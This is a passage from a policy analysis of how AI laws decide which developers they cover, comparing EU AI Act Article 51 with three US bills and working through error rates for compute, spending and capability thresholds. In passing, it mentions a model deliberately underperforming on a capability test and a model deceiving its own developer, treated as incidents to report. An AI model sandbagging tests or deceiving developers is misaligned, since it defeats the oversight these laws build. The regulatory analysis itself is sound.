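| Both of two | 36 | 9 |
| At least two of three | 10 | 25 |

The last row adds a third trigger with the same error rates. This combination does better than a single trigger in both columns, because two independent errors about the same developer are much rarer than one. The Basel Committee's score for banks has a similar advantage, since averaging five categories reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

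A both-test law is also easier to game than an either-test law, because a developer can escape it by getting below whichever threshold is easiest to avoid, instead of having to get below all of them.

### When triggers fail together

Real triggers seldom err independently. The share of dangerous developers that both triggers miss is the share that one misses, multiplied by the share of those that the other misses too. If the capability test misses 60% of the developers that the compute test has missed, an either-test law misses

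0.2 × 0.6 = 12%

which is three times the figure for independent errors. A both-test law would do somewhat better than before, missing 28% instead of 36%, because more of its misses fall on the same developers.

How often two triggers fail together depends on why each one fails. Compute and research spending are a poor pair for catching an efficient laboratory, because a method that saves compute usually saves money too. Compute and capability are a better pair, because an efficient model can still score well on a capability test, and a model that deliberately underperforms on the test still took the same compute to train.

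An exemption can undermine a combination of triggers. The federal framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which user counts and compute thresholds often miss too. A law that combined all three triggers but kept the exemption could still miss a laboratory like DeepSeek. Triggers can also fail together because the same company supplies all the figures, and a developer willing to understate its compute may also understate its spending.

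### Article 51 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law for frontier models that applies when either of two criteria is met. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model meets the first criterion, which the developer can try to rebut. A model below the threshold still qualifies if tests show that it matches the most advanced models.

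In practice, a developer below the threshold has little reason to volunteer such a result, so the Commission's power to designate has to do most of the work there. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces:

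- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, and the first three are close to a single piece of evidence because training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters and training tokens. They diverge for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but needed much less training compute. The Commission could reasonably have given most weight to its test results.

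Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is much weaker than the one in the Digital Markets Act because it settles only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether the model has systemic risk.

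It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model on reach alone. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, makes systemic risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A company with a mediocre but very popular model could argue that the model has no such capabilities. The Commission could reply that Article 51 also allows for an equivalent "impact", and that the recital explaining the article treats reach as an alternative to capability. Both readings are plausible, so a designation would be safer in court if it rested on some evidence of both capability and reach.

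Another good reason for having both routes, according to the recital, is that people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. The Commission can designate a model based on what users discover a year later. A developer can also ask the Commission to reassess a designated model.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the compute threshold. The Act's miss rate is low in theory, but only if the Commission uses this power. America's Financial Stability Oversight Council has not used a similar power since 2014.

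The routes in Article 51 also share a weak point, which is the disputed exclusion of research models that have not reached the market. If a court reads it broadly, a model inside it escapes the capability test, the compute presumption and designation together. Suppose that the three routes each miss 20% of dangerous models independently, but that 10% of dangerous models fall under the exclusion. The routes alone would miss only 0.8%, but the law as a whole would miss

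0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 11%

Adding a fourth route would barely change that figure, while narrowing the exclusion could remove most of it.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they require of developers, and probably in whom they cover.

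The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public history. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 as the core of a much longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text sorts developers into three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the duties of each tier, which add to those of the tiers below it.

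| Tier in the July text | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each model it deploys, and incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration, and reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
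| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That is sensible, but a developer counts as large only if it meets all three tests, for compute, revenue and spending. If each test independently missed 20% of dangerous developers, the three together would miss 49%. The true figure should be lower because companies that train huge models usually also spend and earn a lot, but a company that meets only one or two of the tests still doesn't count as large.

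The spending test is more carefully drafted than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. It counts money when a company pays or owes it, whatever the accounting treatment, so a developer cannot stay below $1 billion by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. It also checks the total on the first day of every month, so a company cannot avoid it by briefly spending less. But it counts spending on security and evaluation, which a company might cut to stay under the threshold. Read literally, the wording on affiliates also groups companies that control one another through an intermediary but leaves out a parent and its direct subsidiary. Congress would need to fix that error before anyone relied on the wording.

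The July text lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* singles this out as a flaw. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and set them at the level that best separates dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking account of better algorithms. But if better algorithms made it possible to train a model with a dangerous ability using less than 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could lower the threshold.

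Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by December 4. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but none of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. The revision may also have changed the July thresholds, so they show only how the sponsors first approached coverage.

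Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release and independent organisations check the developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three proposals from a bipartisan group. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal and external deployment, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

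Both descriptions specify the duties much more exactly than they specify which developers would owe them. Hashim and colleagues give no threshold for either bill. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises rules for "frontier labs" that are "built to adapt as the technology changes", but it gives no test for which labs are covered and names no official who could change one. The words "frontier" and "advanced" can be read broadly or narrowly, since many more models exceed the EU's compute threshold than the one in the state laws.

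Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three. That is a fair judgment of its duties, but a strict duty on five companies may prevent less harm than a modest one on fifty. The point at which a duty begins also acts as a hidden trigger. If a law requires approval only before release, a developer that releases nothing never needs approval, whatever threshold the law uses. A law that requires tests before internal deployment avoids this gap.

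### Four developers

The table illustrates the differences with invented companies. Its first two columns describe the companies, and the others show how Article 51 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would apply to them.

| Developer | Yearly figures | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, trains with 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion revenue, $15 billion AI spending | Systemic-risk duties, through the compute presumption | Duties of all three tiers |
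| Efficient open-weight laboratory, trains with 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $200 million revenue, $400 million AI spending | Lighter duties, unless tests put its model level with the best or the Commission designates it | None |
| Start-up with no product, trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | No revenue, $2 billion AI spending | In dispute, because the model never reaches the market | Incident reports |
| Chatbot company, rents another firm's model | $800 million revenue, $100 million AI spending, 60 million monthly EU users | None as a model developer | None |

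The large laboratory meets every test, so any single trigger would have caught it. Whether combining triggers works better therefore depends on the other three cases.

When a law makes one trigger a required condition, a developer that misses it can escape oversight even if it meets the others. Over 36 months, the efficient laboratory spends $1.2 billion and earns $600 million, which satisfies both financial tests for a large developer in the FRONTIER Act. It still has no obligations under the Act, because only a company that has passed the compute test can enter a higher tier. The bill's emergency powers also apply only to companies that have passed that test. The EU has two ways to bring this laboratory under its rules, but both require someone to test the model, and thousands of people may have downloaded it by then.

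The start-up passes the compute test and, with $6 billion over 36 months, spends six times what the large tier requires. But without $50 million in revenue, it is not a large developer, so it needs no safety framework and no audit. The basic tier requires a report on each model made available to outsiders, but the start-up has no such models, so it has nothing to report. Dropping the revenue test would bring the start-up into the large tier, while the spending test would still exclude small companies. This change would probably add few false positives, since hardly any company that spends $1 billion on AI and trains at that scale would not merit scrutiny.

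MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would also not apply to the start-up until it released something. SAFE would require the start-up's models to be tested before internal use, but only if SAFE's definition of a frontier developer includes a company with no sales.

For the chatbot company, both laws leave the duties with the firm that trained the model. That makes sense for weapons or hacking, because only that firm can retrain the model. It makes much less sense for bad medical advice or emotional dependence, which depend on how the chatbot company designs and markets its product. Under Annex XIII, the company would count as one of the 10,000 business users, despite its 60 million customers. A user threshold would cover it, but requiring it to test for biological weapons would be no use. It should instead have duties on consumer harms, such as the risk assessments that the Digital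 Services Act requires from services it classifies as platforms or search engines.

### Matching the trigger to the duty

The same pair of triggers can suit an either-test rule for one duty and a both-test rule for another. In the example of 1,000 developers, the either-test rule covers 32 more dangerous developers than the both-test rule and 162 more harmless ones. It is worth choosing if

benefit per extra dangerous developer > (162 ÷ 32) × cost per harmless developer

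or about five times the cost of one needless burden. Suppose that a yearly report costs a company $50,000. The broader rule then pays if each report from a dangerous developer prevents about $253,000 of harm on average. If such a developer has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its report needs to lower that chance by only 0.025 percentage points, for example because an official reads it and asks the right question.

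If the duty is to hold back a model, and a needless delay costs the developer $50 million, the broader rule is worthwhile only if blocking each extra dangerous developer prevents about $253 million of harm. Removing a 10% chance of $1 billion of damage is worth only $100 million, so the narrower rule is better. Removing a 10% chance of $10 billion of damage is worth $1 billion, which would make the broader rule better even for blocking. People disagree about release licences partly because some expect catastrophes and others don't.

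A law can also apply triggers in sequence, using a cheap test to decide who has to take an expensive one. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute this way. The law then covers a developer only if both tests flag it. Because a developer that the filter misses never takes the second test, the filter should be broad. Suppose a filter misses only 5% of dangerous developers but sends 30% of harmless ones on to the second test, a thorough capability test that costs $1 million and has the same error rates as before.

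| Design | Tests needed | Cost | Dangerous developers caught | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 1,000 | $1 billion | 80 | 90 |
| Broad filter, then test | 365 | $365 million | 76 | 27 |

The filter saves $635 million and spares 63 harmless developers but misses four dangerous ones, which is about $159 million saved for each dangerous developer missed. If the filter missed 20% of dangerous developers, the law would catch only 64 of them.

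Broad reporting also makes designation more reliable, because an authority cannot designate a company it has not heard of. If an authority correctly designates nine in ten of the dangerous developers it knows about, but knows about only half of them, it misses 55% of the total. If reporting raises the share it knows about to 95%, it misses about 15%. Reports of near misses are the most useful for this purpose. The July FRONTIER text requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and they must report stolen model weights, loss of control or a model's deception of its own developer even if nobody has yet been harmed.

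The July text bases blocking orders on evidence about the particular model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any model above 10^26 FLOP that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, however little its developer earns. An order based on a preliminary finding could last at most 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding, would expire after 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

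This is a good match between trigger and duty. The government can act fast on weak evidence, but only briefly, and it needs better evidence to continue. The compute condition fits badly, though. It is a convenient way to decide who files reports, but once an official has credible evidence that a model is about to help somebody kill people, it no longer matters how much compute was used to train it. Dropping that condition for emergency orders would burden harmless developers very little, because the government would still have to find an imminent risk before issuing one.

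### More layers, more lawyers

The objection to combining triggers is that companies have to measure, dispute and plan around each one. If compute is the only trigger, a start-up safely below the threshold knows the rules don't cover it. If an authority can also designate the start-up, its investors have to consider a risk that nobody can calculate. Each threshold also needs its own measurement rules and updates, and lawmakers have struggled to keep even one number current.

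Much of this burden is avoidable. A single annual return could collect compute, spending, user numbers and listed activities, using the same definitions for every duty. In the example, an either-test rule covers 267 developers, so reports at $50,000 each would cost about $13 million a year, roughly the price of 13 thorough tests. A law can also delay the heavier duties until some time after a developer crosses a threshold or receives a notice. The July text gives a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish its framework, and the Digital Services Act has a similar grace period. The start-up's investors would still not know whether an authority will designate it, but they would know that it would have time to prepare before the heavier duties applied.

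The objection is stronger when the layers come from different governments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the discussion draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Without such a clause, federal and state triggers both apply. A developer above 10^26 FLOP with $600 million of revenue last year and $900 million of AI spending over three years would count as a large developer in California but not under the July text. Two audits under two definitions would cost it more without necessarily making anyone safer. But state laws may cover a developer that a federal definition misses, and a federal law could keep that benefit by accepting a state audit in place of its own.

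Staff are the harder limit. In a critique of another federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing agency, can keep up. It notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That argument weakens as the requirement covers more models. If developers added 68 models a year above 10^26 FLOP, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, an agency that could test 20 thoroughly would have to delay the other 48, approve them without testing, or test all 68 badly.

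FRONTIER and MONITOR would use licensed private verifiers, which are one way to add capacity. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours them because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law, and methods could change with the technology. But the government would still need people who can tell a good verifier from a bad one, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". An understaffed agency could collect reports from hundreds of developers and read the alarming ones first, but it could not run a release test for hundreds of models. The trigger for release testing therefore has to be narrow enough for the staff Congress is willing to fund.
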